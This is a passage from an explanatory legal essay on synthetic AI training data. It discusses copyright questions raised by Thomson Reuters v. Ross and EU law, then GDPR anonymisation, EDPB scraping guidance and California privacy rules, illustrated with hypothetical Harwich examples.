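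Bibas compared each question with its headnote and the underlying opinion. He found that 2,243 questions, or 79%, infringed. He decided only the ones he considered obvious, where the question's language closely followed the headnote but not the opinion, and left the others for trial. A jury would also have to determine whether any of the 2,243 copyrights had expired.

The headnotes and questions are under seal, so Bibas invented an example based on a famous Supreme Court opinion about originality. His headnote defines originality as independent creation plus "some minimal degree of creativity." His question asks, in nearly the same words, whether that is what originality means. A generator makes this kind of change when it turns a sentence into a question. The invented headnote also follows the opinion quite closely, so under his own rule this pair might have had to go to a jury.

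Ross argued that its questions could infringe only if they were virtually identical to the headnotes, because so little in a headnote is protectable. Bibas rejected that as a separate test but accepted the principle that the less protected expression a work contains, the more similar a copy must be to infringe. The same degree of rewording could therefore infringe the copyright in a comic essay but not in a product specification. A dataset creator who applies one similarity threshold to every page does not account for this difference.

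Bibas also had to decide whether copyright protected the headnotes. In 2023 he had left that question to a jury because he thought the answer depended on how much their text overlapped with the opinions. He now thought that even a headnote quoting an opinion word for word was original, and compared the editor to a sculptor who chooses what to cut from a block of marble.

Ross's remaining argument was merger. If there are only one or a few ways to express an idea, the expression merges with the idea and copyright protects neither, since otherwise the first person to write the idea down would own it. In 2019 the Third Circuit had rejected this defence for a banana costume because, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Silvertop Associates Inc. v. Kangaroo Manufacturing Inc*, there are many other ways to make a costume resemble a banana. Bibas similarly said that there are many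 ways to express a point of law.

The merger doctrine matters a good deal for question-and-answer data. There are very few sensible ways to ask when Joan Pettifer opened her bakery, so nobody can hold copyright in the question, even if the blogger had printed it in her own post.

### The appeal

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, but kept fighting the case. The Third Circuit affirmed Bibas's ruling on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves, writing for three judges, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

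The judges accepted that the headnotes have the small amount of creativity that copyright requires for originality. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), they reasoned that an editor had to choose which legal issue a headnote would cover and which facts and reasoning to include, then describe the point accurately and briefly, in a way that made sense by itself.

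Authors Alliance, a non-profit that supports authors who want their work widely read, responded that the court had got the merger doctrine wrong and done a disservice to fair use. There is a reasonable case for the first complaint, because Westlaw's guidelines leave few ways to write a given headnote. They tell editors to be accurate, generally to follow the court's own language and to stay within 800 characters where possible. The editor chooses which point of law to state, but a point of law is an idea, and choosing an idea doesn't make anyone its owner. The best reply to the complaint is probably that the editor also chooses how much of the facts and reasoning to include, and two competent editors might choose differently. This seems convincing for a headnote that condenses three pages of argument, but less so for one that repeats a sentence of the opinion.

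Ross defended the purpose of its copying by stressing that its users never saw a headnote. The system turned the memos into numerical data during training and afterwards showed users only passages from opinions. TechSpot reports that the judges regarded training as an intermediate step towards a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

Bibas considered market harm in two markets, one for legal-research platforms and a potential one for data to train legal AI. Ross had to show that its copying would not affect either market, and it failed to do so. Bibas thought it irrelevant whether Thomson Reuters had ever used or sold its headnotes for training. His approach conflicts with *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, where the judges refused to count lost training fees.

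The parties argued about this again in June 2026. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports Thomson Reuters' argument that a market for training data must exist, since Ross had paid a third party for such data after being refused a licence. Ross replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters' argument could apply to many synthetic datasets, because a developer that pays to have someone's pages rewritten shows that it values training data made from them. When the judges affirmed, they noted that Ross had advertised prices in line with Westlaw's and that some law firms had switched.

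The appeal did not settle whether the memo questions were too similar to the headnotes. Bibas had referred only two issues to the appeals court, originality and fair use, and Ross no longer disputed that the drafters had copied. The finding most relevant to rewritten text is that a question made from a short passage can infringe the copyright in that passage. It therefore remains one trial judge's ruling, which other courts need not follow.

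Ross has asked all the active judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

### Would the same reasoning cover a generator?

The appeal judges pointed out that Ross's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing opinions. That may limit what they decided about fair use, but it has little bearing on whether derived training text infringes, because the memos were newly written. A language model can write a question that follows a headnote as closely as a lawyer's would, and copyright law doesn't require the copier to be human. Bibas's comparison would work equally well on a page from FineWeb and the FAQ a generator made from it.

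The fair use ruling in *Ross* is harder to apply to synthetic text. Ross copied Westlaw's work to compete with it. A developer who rewrites a baking blog to train a general-purpose model isn't competing with the blogger for readers in any ordinary sense. But a company that rewrites a medical publisher's reference pages to train a service that answers doctors' questions wants the same customers as the publisher. It's difficult to see why the result there should differ from *Ross* just because the service writes its answers instead of retrieving them.

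Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), makes a related criticism of Bibas's decision. He finds its distinction from generative AI murky and objects that Bibas did not address comparable cases, such as those on plagiarism detection and on scanning library books for text analysis. Sag therefore doubts the ruling, but a weak distinction also gives rights holders a reason to extend it to generative AI. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, supports the decision and considers it a warning to generative AI companies. Copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

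Madigan is probably right to expect trouble for developers who compete with their sources. The ruling is weaker evidence about general web text, because competition was so important to the result.

Bibas's reasoning on the third fair-use factor, the amount taken, could leave a dataset creator worse off than Ross. He decided that factor in Ross's favour because Ross had not made the headnotes available to the public, since the memos stayed inside the company. A creator who posts a rewritten dataset online makes any expression it contains available to everyone, and so loses that advantage.

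He also refused to apply *Sega* and similar decisions, because they concerned computer code and the copying had been necessary to reach the unprotected material inside it. Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, or paid LegalEase to do so. A creator who extracts facts from web pages can sometimes show that the copying was necessary. There is no free alternative source if only the Harwich blog records how many loaves Pettifer sells in the rain, but the creator has less need for any particular page if 50 of them give the height of a mountain. The distinction between code and text is a more serious obstacle, because a judge who confines *Sega* to software would reject the argument for both facts.

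As of early December 2026, no American or European lawsuit appears to have expressly claimed that a synthetic training dataset infringes the works a model generated it from. One reason may be that most such datasets are secret, so copyright owners cannot compare them with their own pages. FinePhrase and Nemotron-CC are public, however, and the owner of a large website could search them for its pages.

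### When the generator never saw the page

In closed-book generation, the page's owner also has to prove copying. Bibas inferred it in *Ross* from the drafters' access to Westlaw and the resemblance between the texts. A blogger could try to do the same by showing that the generator had trained on her post and that the output resembles it. The training would be difficult to prove if the developer keeps its data secret, though a long word-for-word match would be hard to explain without copying.

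If the generator reproduces a memorised passage, the dataset creator can infringe without knowing it. The creator is still liable, but not knowing reduces the damages. Ross could not claim this reduction because Westlaw's headnotes carry a copyright notice. A closed-book creator who never saw the page or its notice would have a better argument for reduced damages.

Most closed-book text resembles no particular source, but several plaintiffs have argued that it still infringes. They claim that the developer copied their works without permission to train the model, that everything the model generates is based on that training, and that every output is therefore a derivative work. If this were correct, a synthetic textbook chapter on humidity would infringe the copyright in every unlicensed page used to train the generator, including pages on unrelated subjects.

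Oren Bracha, a copyright scholar at the University of Texas, rejects this reading of the derivative-work right in *Generating Derivatives* (2024). He argues that a work is legally derivative only if it contains some of the earlier work's protected expression, even if the earlier work was indispensable in making it. On this view, a novelist who learned to write from stolen paperbacks may owe money for them, but that doesn't give their authors any rights in the novel.

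Courts have largely required a derivative work to be substantially similar to its source. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), a playwright claimed that the film *E.T.* derived from her musical and argued that substantial similarity was unnecessary. The Ninth Circuit rejected her definition of a derivative work as absurdly broad. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick was unconvinced by artists suing Stability AI who claimed that every image from its generator was a derivative work. A month later, Judge Chhabria dismissed the equivalent claim about Llama's outputs in *Kadrey* because the plaintiffs had not alleged that any output resembled their books.

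Bracha's position seems clearly better as an account of what infringes. The phrase "based upon", taken alone, would cover nearly all writing, and the statute's examples are all works that retain something of the original. But his argument does not protect a developer from liability for the earlier copying. In the United States, a copyright owner can claim the infringer's profits that are attributable to the infringement. If a company unlawfully copies pages and uses them to make a synthetic dataset that it sells, the owners can try to recover some of the proceeds even if no row of the dataset infringes.

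Most owners would receive a trivial share of the profits. Suppose a company earns $200,000 in profit from a dataset that drew equally on 50,000 copied pages. Each page's share would be $4, before the company deducts whatever it can attribute to its own work. A publisher that owned 30,000 of the pages would have a claim worth pursuing, since its share would be $120,000 before the same deduction.

### Partial copying and adaptation in the EU

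EU law gives authors control over reproduction "in whole or in part", with no separate test of substantial similarity. In *Infopaq* (2009), a case about a Danish news-monitoring service, the Court of Justice held that storing an 11-word extract from a newspaper article could be reproduction in part if those words expressed the author's own intellectual creation. In December 2025, in *Mio and konektra*, a pair of cases about furniture designs, the court said that infringement depends on whether the new item recognisably reproduces the creative elements of the earlier one, not on whether the two give a similar overall impression.

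This could make the question about Pettifer and the dog riskier in Europe than in the United States. An American judge might consider one simile too little to matter. A European judge would ask whether the simile is creative and whether a reader can recognise it in the answer, and both seem likely. The close paraphrase would infringe many times over for the same reason, but the list of facts would not.

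In Germany, two newspapers sued Perlentaucher, an online culture magazine that published short abstracts of newspaper book reviews and licensed them to online bookshops. The Federal Court of Justice held in 2010 that anyone may report a review's content in their own words, but that an abstract can infringe if it takes over enough of the reviewer's distinctive phrasing. It sent the case back to a court in Frankfurt, which examined the abstracts individually and found that some infringed. A generator that summarises reviews would tend to have the same problem, because a reviewer's most striking phrases are often the quickest way to convey the verdict.

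National rules on adaptation differ. French law broadly forbids translating or adapting a work without the author's consent. German law generally requires consent only when someone publishes or exploits the adaptation, so a company that translates pages for an internal experiment has more freedom than one that releases the translations. A new text that keeps a sufficient distance from the original is not an adaptation.

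Germany also exempts purely technical changes required for text and data mining, such as converting a page to another file format. That exemption probably doesn't cover rewriting, which goes beyond what mining technically requires.

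## When is synthetic data still personal data?

A dataset creator can remove every trace of a blogger's wording and still publish facts about the people she wrote about. The creator has to comply with the GDPR if those facts are personal data. Because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous datasets, creators have a strong incentive to call synthetic data anonymous.

In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB asks whether the information relates to a natural person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either question is no, the data is anonymous.

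Information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. The sentence about when Joan Pettifer opened her bakery relates to her by content. A valuation of her shop describes a building, but relates to her by purpose if a tax office uses it to calculate her bill. The EDPB's example of effect is location data that a taxi firm collects to plan better routes but that also shows when each driver takes a break.

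Identifying people means distinguishing them from others in some context, so that they can be treated differently. A name does this, but so can a combination of ordinary details. Several people on a street may be wearing black suits and several may be walking dogs, but perhaps only one is doing both. For data not to be personal, the chance of identification has to be insignificant in practice, though not zero, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Those means depend on cost, time, technology and what other information the person can get. The EDPB warns against arguing that nobody would be motivated to identify people, because motives change and identification can happen by accident.

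### Why the answer can differ between holders

In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The case, *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), followed the collapse of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on a decision about compensation. It sent 1,104 of their comments to the consultants Deloitte, each labelled with a random code that only the SRB could match to a name. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their views.

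The judges held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. The coded comments were still personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if Deloitte could not work out who had written them. The EDPB had warned that this approach could let organisations take data outside the law by handing it to someone else, even where that put people at significant risk. The judges replied that the data is personal again if the recipient passes it to a third party who may be able to identify the people. They also pointed out that a company cannot inform people of their rights if it cannot tell who they are.

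The SRB still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte. According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), that duty arose when the SRB collected the comments, so it depended only on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters.

A creator who keeps the scraped pages is in much the same position as the SRB, and a developer who receives only the synthetic text under tight controls may be in Deloitte's. But if the creator hires a company to run the generator on its behalf, the EDPB would judge whether the data is personal from the creator's point of view for both the creator and the company.

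Publishing a dataset removes most of this flexibility. In *OC v Commission* (2024), an EU body issued a press release about a researcher without naming her. The judges asked whether its readers, who included investigative journalists, could reasonably identify her, including by searching the internet. Similarly, neighbours, former employers, data brokers and anyone else can download a public dataset. The dataset is anonymous for all of them only if none is reasonably likely to identify anyone in it. A licence term forbidding re-identification helps a little, but the EDPB does not treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law.

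This is a serious problem for rewritten comments like those in the experiment by Amin and colleagues, which contained no names but kept distinctive opinions. After *EDPS v SRB*, a faithfully rewritten opinion presumably still relates to the person who first expressed it, and a web search may be enough to identify that person.

### The EDPB's three criteria

The EDPB adopted its draft Guidelines 02/2026 in July 2026 to replace guidance from 2014. Comments closed on 30 October, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that much of such a draft usually survives consultation. The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR, but White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

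Under the draft, a creator can presume that a dataset is anonymous if it meets three criteria.

- **No Record Isolation:** the dataset contains no unique combination of details that relates to a single individual. A "record" means everything in the dataset known to relate to the same person, so twelve question-and-answer pairs about an unnamed baker on Harwich quay may form one record. The more they reveal, the more likely that record is to be unique.
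- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to one about the same person in another dataset, as Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains. For scraped data, the obvious place to look for a match is the web itself.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the dataset to draw a conclusion that is both "specific" and "meaningful". A specific conclusion is about one identifiable person. It is also meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the dataset, and could not have come from general knowledge or information about the wider population.

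The EDPB illustrates the third criterion with a bank that studies anonymised loan records and finds that people with certain characteristics often default. The bank can then predict that a new applicant with those characteristics will default. That prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old loan records personal data about the applicant, who was never in them. However, inferring that someone was among the sources (membership inference) can breach the criterion if it reveals something about them, such as that they belong to a particular club.

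In paragraph 82 of the draft, the EDPB groups synthetic data with AI models as data "aggregated to represent correlations between elements of the original information". It warns that someone can use what they already know about a person to query such data and learn something new. For example, someone who knows when and where Pettifer opened her bakery could look up similar rows in a synthetic table. If those rows all show 11 staff because the generator memorised her listing, the table reveals something about her business, but if they show four because small seaside bakeries usually have four, it reveals only a general pattern.

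That description suits a generator fitted to a table better than it suits rewriting. A rewritten page usually comes from one page about particular people, so it is not really an aggregate. The creator should probably test it for isolation and linkage as carefully as they would test an edited copy of the original.

### What happens when a dataset fails

A dataset that fails one of the criteria may still be anonymous, but its creator has to investigate further. PPC Land's *edpb replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, so the survey fails the No Record Isolation criterion. It can still be anonymous if nothing in the answers points to a particular person. Most collections of free text will have the same problem with uniqueness.

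If someone can link a record to another dataset, the creator applies the criteria again to the combined information. A failure of No Inference is harder to dismiss because it already involves a conclusion about an identifiable person. The creator might argue that nobody with access to the dataset has the other information needed to reach that conclusion. That argument could be convincing for a dataset that stays inside one company, but rarely for a public one.

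Identification also has to be reasonably reliable. In another of the EDPB's examples, an analyst estimates the salaries of a company's employees and gets one right, but this does not breach No Inference because the analyst cannot tell which estimate is correct.

In the experiment by Amin and colleagues, someone who recognised an identifying detail in the synthetic version of Postings could be about 96% sure that it came from a record Gemini had rewritten (116 matches out of 121). In the finance data, the same guess would be right only about 55% of the time (17 out of 31). The EDPB counts a technique as successful even if it reliably identifies only one person in a large dataset, so a low average success rate is not a complete defence.

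### Comparing the output with and without one person

To find out whether a conclusion depends on someone's data, the creator should ideally trace how an observer would reach it. If that is impossible, the EDPB suggests removing everything about that person from the source data, running the same process again, and comparing the two synthetic datasets. If an observer can reach the conclusion from the original dataset but not from the second, it relies on that person's data.

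Suppose a retired harbour pilot in Harwich writes on an open beekeeping forum, under a username, that he stopped lifting full hives in 2019 after doctors diagnosed him with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. A creator scrapes the forum and uses a generator to turn the posts into questions and answers without names. To produce A(D′), the creator removes the pilot's posts and everyone's replies about his illness, then runs the generator again.

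| Question and answer in A(D) | Likely result in A(D′) | What a neighbour could conclude about the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you keep bees with a muscle disease? A retired harbour pilot in Harwich stopped lifting full hives after a diagnosis of myasthenia gravis in 2019." | It disappears | He has the disease, which the neighbour learns from his own posts |
| "Why does myasthenia gravis make lifting difficult? It makes muscles tire quickly." | A similar answer could still appear | If the neighbour already knows he has the disease, that his arms tire quickly, which is general medical knowledge |
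| "What do older beekeepers complain about most? Their backs." | It hardly changes | He may have a bad back, which is a guess from beekeepers in general |

Only the first answer, A(D), is personal data about the pilot. After reading it, a neighbour can be almost certain that the pilot has the disease, whereas A(D′) gives the neighbour no reason to put the chance above the general rate of roughly one in 5,000. Differential privacy mathematically limits this kind of difference.

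The comparison shows that the answer relates to the pilot, but not whether anyone can identify him. The neighbour can, because Harwich presumably has very few retired harbour pilots who keep bees. A stranger could search for the same details and find the forum post.

The comparison is easy for rewriting. Removing the pilot's posts also removes the question and answer made from them, so a creator who logs which post produced which answer doesn't need to run anything twice. Testing a generator fitted to a whole collection takes much more computation, because the creator would have to retrain it without each person's posts in turn. Generators also choose words partly at random, so the creator would need several runs on D and D′ to distinguish a real difference from chance.

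A ready-made generator may have trained on the forum before the creator scraped it. It could then reproduce the pilot's story even from D′, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that his data made no difference. A creator who has deleted the sources can't make the comparison at all. In that case, the EDPB would accept evidence that an observer could have reached the conclusion from general knowledge.

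### Some harder cases

A few personal records can bring a whole dataset under the GDPR. If one in a million of FinePhrase's 1.35 billion samples identified somebody, 1,350 samples would contain personal data. Sidley reads the draft as requiring a separate assessment of each record. But the EDPB adds that all of a mixed dataset counts as personal data unless its holder handles the personal and non-personal records separately. The dataset's creator would presumably delete the 1,350 samples if they could be found. If they couldn't, the creator would have to apply the GDPR to the entire dataset.

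The GDPR has no general exception for public figures or for facts that are already public. A synthetic answer that gives a living minister's name and age is personal data, even if her age is general knowledge. General knowledge matters when someone infers a fact about her from data that does not mention her. The GDPR does not protect the dead, but SYNTH, which its makers generated largely from Wikipedia articles, almost certainly contains personal data about living people. The minister's public role may make it easier to justify using her data, but the GDPR still applies.

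False statements can also be personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that people may extract inaccurate personal data from a model because the model infers it statistically. Suppose a closed-book generator falsely writes that Joan Pettifer closed her bakery after a food-poisoning outbreak. Removing every page about her from the training data might not prevent this, because a prompt that mentions her could be enough to produce the claim. The sentence is still about her and could harm her. Comparing A(D) with A(D′) is therefore a poor test of whether text that names someone is personal data.

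A synthetic record that matches a real person by coincidence is harder to classify. The synthetic row "R. Hallam, CO12, 2003, 4 staff" might fit a real Rachel Hallam who runs a bakery in Harwich but was not in the scraped listings. The generator would have produced the row without her data, so by the EDPB's reasoning it reveals nothing about her. That seems right as long as people use the row only as one example among thousands. But if a lender found it and used it to assess her loan application, it would relate to her by purpose, wherever it came from. The creator might also struggle to prove that the match was a coincidence, particularly after deleting the listings.

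### Anonymising data is also processing

Even if the output is anonymous, the creator needs a legal ground under the GDPR to put the pilot's post into a prompt, because doing so processes his personal data. The post concerns his health, so the creator also needs one of the narrower exemptions for sensitive data.

The EDPB presumes that anonymisation has the same legal ground as the earlier processing if it is part of the same activity and has the same purpose. This helps a creator more if they scraped the forum to make anonymous data than if they scraped it for something else and decided to anonymise it later. Anonymising the posts immediately and deleting the originals may also strengthen a claim to legitimate interest.

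The creator should tell people that it will use their data to produce anonymous data, and should keep records of how it tested the result. The creator must not describe the dataset as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people in it are still identifiable. Anonymous data can become personal again as search tools improve or more information becomes available, so the EDPB recommends rechecking the data periodically and leaving a safety margin. The margin is especially important for a published dataset, because its creator can't recall the copies.

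### Can a generator be anonymous?

Anyone who trains a generator on scraped records also has to consider whether the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores none, because it holds only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The authority accepted that the model's output can be personal data. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for its view, and the EDPB concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, so regulators have to assess each model individually.

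Some models, such as those that imitate a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. Other models count as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident. A model that only a company's employees can use may need to withstand fewer kinds of attack than one that anyone can download.

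Developers can support a claim that a model is anonymous by testing it against known attacks, but the EDPB points out that passing these tests shows resistance only to those attacks. Developers also need to document their anonymization measures. If a regulator can't confirm from the documentation that the measures worked, it may find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

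An anonymous generator can still produce personal data if its prompts contain it. When the generator rewrites a web page, the page is in the prompt, and details such as the pilot's illness can be copied into the output. If the prompts contain nothing about real people, the output should reveal nothing about the people in the training data. A generator that is not anonymous may still produce an anonymous dataset if none of the personal data it memorised appears in the output. Its creator could then publish the dataset and keep the generator private.

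### California's different approach

American law is generally more permissive about information from the open web. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, applies to organisations such as hospitals and insurers, not to a beekeeping forum. Many states have their own privacy laws. The best known, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), covers businesses above certain thresholds but generally not non-profits such as Common Crawl.

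The CCPA defines personal information about as broadly as the GDPR, and since 2025 it has expressly stated that AI systems can contain it. However, it excludes "publicly available" information. That category includes government records and anything a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. It also includes information disclosed by someone the person told, if the person did not restrict it to a specific audience. If the pilot lived in California, the Act would probably not cover his open forum post, even though it concerns his health, but it probably would cover a post in a private support group.

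The exclusion has limits. In 2022 California's attorney general took the view that inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone are personal information, even if the underlying facts were public. A false statement that a generator invents about a real person also seems to fall outside the exclusion, since neither the person nor the media published it. The Act might therefore cover the invented food-poisoning story about a Californian baker but not the true date she opened her shop.

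California has a separate rule on de-identified data for information that was not public. Rijo (2026) observes in *Explaining de-identification* that de-identification has a legal rather than a technical purpose, and California's rule sets conditions for the business as well as for the data. It must not be reasonably possible to use the data to infer information about a particular consumer or to link the data to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep it that way, publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and bind every recipient by contract to the same requirements. Virginia and Colorado have similar rules.

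A company that turns private customer messages into synthetic conversations and lets anyone download them without terms would not meet the contract requirement, however thoroughly it had removed people's details. The EU would not require a contract for truly anonymous conversations, and having one would not make identifiable conversations anonymous.

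## What does data protection law require of someone who scrapes personal data?

Anyone who scrapes a page about living people has duties towards those people, even if the resulting synthetic dataset is anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out those duties in detail. The board adopted the guidelines as a draft on 7 July 2026 and had apparently not finalised them by early December.

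The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web, or reuse what others have scraped, to train generative AI. It excludes organisations that scrape data only to supply it to others, so it may not cover a creator who publishes a synthetic dataset without training a model. The GDPR still applies to that creator, and a regulator would probably reason in much the same way as the draft does.

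Suppose a company in Lyon wants synthetic questions and answers for a chatbot about hobbies. It scrapes the Harwich blog that mentions Joan Pettifer and the beekeeping forum where the retired pilot described his illness. The GDPR covers companies based in the EU wherever the people in their data live, so it protects Pettifer and the pilot even though they live in England.

### Who is responsible

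Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data. A processor acts only on a controller's instructions. The EDPB looks at who actually made the decisions, so the organisation that runs the scraper is not always the controller.

| Arrangement | Controller |
|---|---|
| The Lyon company hires a firm to scrape particular sites on its written instructions | The company; the firm is a processor |
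| The company downloads an archive that someone else scraped for their own purposes | Each for its own processing |
| Two companies jointly choose the purpose and the sites; one scrapes and the other trains | Both, jointly |
| The company sends pages to a hosted generator that processes them only on its instructions | The company; the generator's provider is a processor |
| The provider also keeps the pages to improve its own model | The company for its dataset; the provider for its own training |

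The draft doesn't discuss the suppliers of generators, so the last two rows apply the GDPR's general rules.

A company that downloads a ready-made archive of scraped data needs its own legal ground for reusing the data, separate from the scraper's. It should also be careful in choosing the model that generates its synthetic data. According to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026), regulators can take action against businesses that deploy another company's model without assessing whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully.

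### Why consent is rarely available

The Lyon company has no relationship with the people on the pages it scrapes and usually cannot identify them, let alone ask them all for consent beforehand. The EDPB therefore thinks consent will most probably not be available. Some people don't know that information about them is online. Pettifer, for example, may never have read the blog. Posting on an open page is not consent to scraping for a particular purpose.

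The EDPB says that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. Under the GDPR, consent requires a clear affirmative act by the person concerned. The website's operator controls robots.txt, and the person whose data is scraped probably doesn't know the file exists.

### Legitimate interest

Private organisations therefore usually rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground, finalised on 10 November, warn controllers against choosing it automatically just because it seems less demanding than the others. A controller has to assess three conditions before it starts processing the data, document the result and satisfy all three.

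**The interest** must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gives developing a chatbot to assist users as an example of such an interest, so the Lyon company should have no difficulty meeting this requirement. A company that scrapes the forum in case the posts turn out to be useful would find it harder to meet. For a general-purpose model with no settled use, the EDPB recommends stating why the model is being developed, including whether the purpose is commercial or scientific.

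**Necessity** means that the processing serves the interest and that no equally effective method would intrude less on people. The EDPB suggests that a developer may have to narrow its collection criteria instead of scraping a large part of the web. The Lyon company could collect the forum's threads on hive care and skip the members' profiles.

**Balancing** weighs the interest against the effect on the people concerned. The EDPB considers how private the data is, how many people it covers, what might happen to them and whether they could reasonably expect this use. It also considers a chilling effect, since people may censor themselves if they think companies collect everything they post.

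Two of the draft's examples deal with whether people can reasonably expect scraping. In Example 4, someone uploads data to an open platform that doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that it may happen. The EDPB thinks this person can reasonably expect AI developers to scrape the data. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs against scrapers and says it doesn't allow AI development with its users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect scraping. Many sites fall between these examples, such as a forum that neither blocks scrapers nor warns its members about them.

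Examples 6 and 7 apply the whole test. In Example 6, a company collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and takes no extra measures to protect the recordings or prevent misuse. It cannot rely on legitimate interest. In Example 7, the developer of a text model generally can rely on it. The developer uses only freely accessible sources in which the people concerned have manifestly made the content public themselves, and excludes copyrighted works whose owners have opted out of mining. It also limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources.

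Few web scrapes would meet the standard of Example 7, because much of the web consists of people writing about other people. Pettifer, for example, did not publish the post about her bakery. The EDPB doesn't suggest that everything short of this standard fails, but it gives little guidance on the many cases between its two examples. A developer who would otherwise fail the balancing test can add safeguards, but these must go beyond what the GDPR already requires.

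### The French guidance

The Lyon company's regulator is the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL's information sheet of 5 January, *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), takes much the same position as the later EDPB draft: scraping is not prohibited as such, developers generally rely on legitimate interest, and each case needs its own assessment.

The CNIL separates mandatory measures from additional safeguards, while the EDPB phrases most of its measures as things a controller "should" do. A French developer therefore gets a clearer idea of the minimum. The CNIL mainly warns that copyright, database rights or a site's terms may forbid scraping that the GDPR would allow, whereas in Example 7 the EDPB also counts respect for copyright opt-outs when weighing the privacy balance.

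The CNIL has also called more openly for a specific law on scraping, and offers its sheet as guidance in the meantime. Without such a law, it has rejected some scraping by public authorities looking for offences, though it has accepted web searches for leaked information under strict safeguards.

### Telling people

Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns companies not to rely on this exception routinely, because it is mainly for archiving, research and statistics. Companies must weigh the effort against the effect on people across the whole dataset, considering the number of people, the age of the data and any safeguards.

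In Example 2, a developer collects a huge volume of social media and forum posts going back 20 years. The posts contain no direct identifiers and the developer cannot contact the people who wrote them, so a public notice is enough. In Example 3, a developer collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses. The EDPB expects that developer to inform each member.

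If the beekeepers use pseudonyms and show no email addresses, the Lyon company is closer to Example 2. But the developer in that example also excludes pages that directly identify people, and the bakery post names Pettifer and her town, so the company could easily write to her. Her post doesn't settle the matter, because the test concerns the dataset as a whole, but the company would have a better case for a public notice if it dropped pages like hers.

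The public notice must describe the categories of data, the purposes, the legal ground and the sources. If a complete list of sources would take disproportionate effort, the EDPB wants a list that is as complete as possible and explains what is missing and why. It considers a searchable list of web addresses good practice. Common Crawl records the address of every page it stores, so a creator who starts from its archive could produce such a list.

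A company that reuses a scraped dataset should also explain how to contact the controller that supplied it. If the Lyon company bought rewritten text from a creator who had used Common Crawl's archive, Pettifer might have to read three notices to learn how her name reached the chatbot, and she would have no particular reason to look for any of them.

### Filtering, objection and deletion

The EDPB expects a controller to set precise criteria before collecting anything, take an inventory of the data it plans to collect and filter out categories it doesn't need. It also expects the controller to avoid sites used mainly by children and sites whose operators use robots.txt or CAPTCHAs to clearly oppose scraping. Ignoring robots.txt can therefore weaken a company's position under privacy law as well as copyright law.

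During and after collection, the controller should remove details with a recognisable format, such as phone numbers. These filters won't catch descriptions such as "a retired harbour pilot in Harwich". The EDPB also recommends recording when the company scraped each page, to show how current the information is. Rewriting can easily remove the date, so a 2019 post about Pettifer's daily sales could become an undated statement that she sells 60 loaves a day.

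If processing is based on legitimate interest, people can object to it for reasons connected with their own situation. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The EDPB suggests going further by letting people object in advance without giving a reason, perhaps through an opt-out list where they enter their usernames for particular sites.

A controller that cannot identify the people in its data doesn't have to collect more information to answer their requests. It can set aside a request for access or deletion until the person gives enough information to be identified. The pilot could do that by giving his username. The company would then have to find his post and every synthetic answer it made from it. If it had already published the answers, the GDPR would also require it to take reasonable steps to notify others using them, which is difficult when anyone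 can download the dataset anonymously.

### Health, politics and other sensitive data

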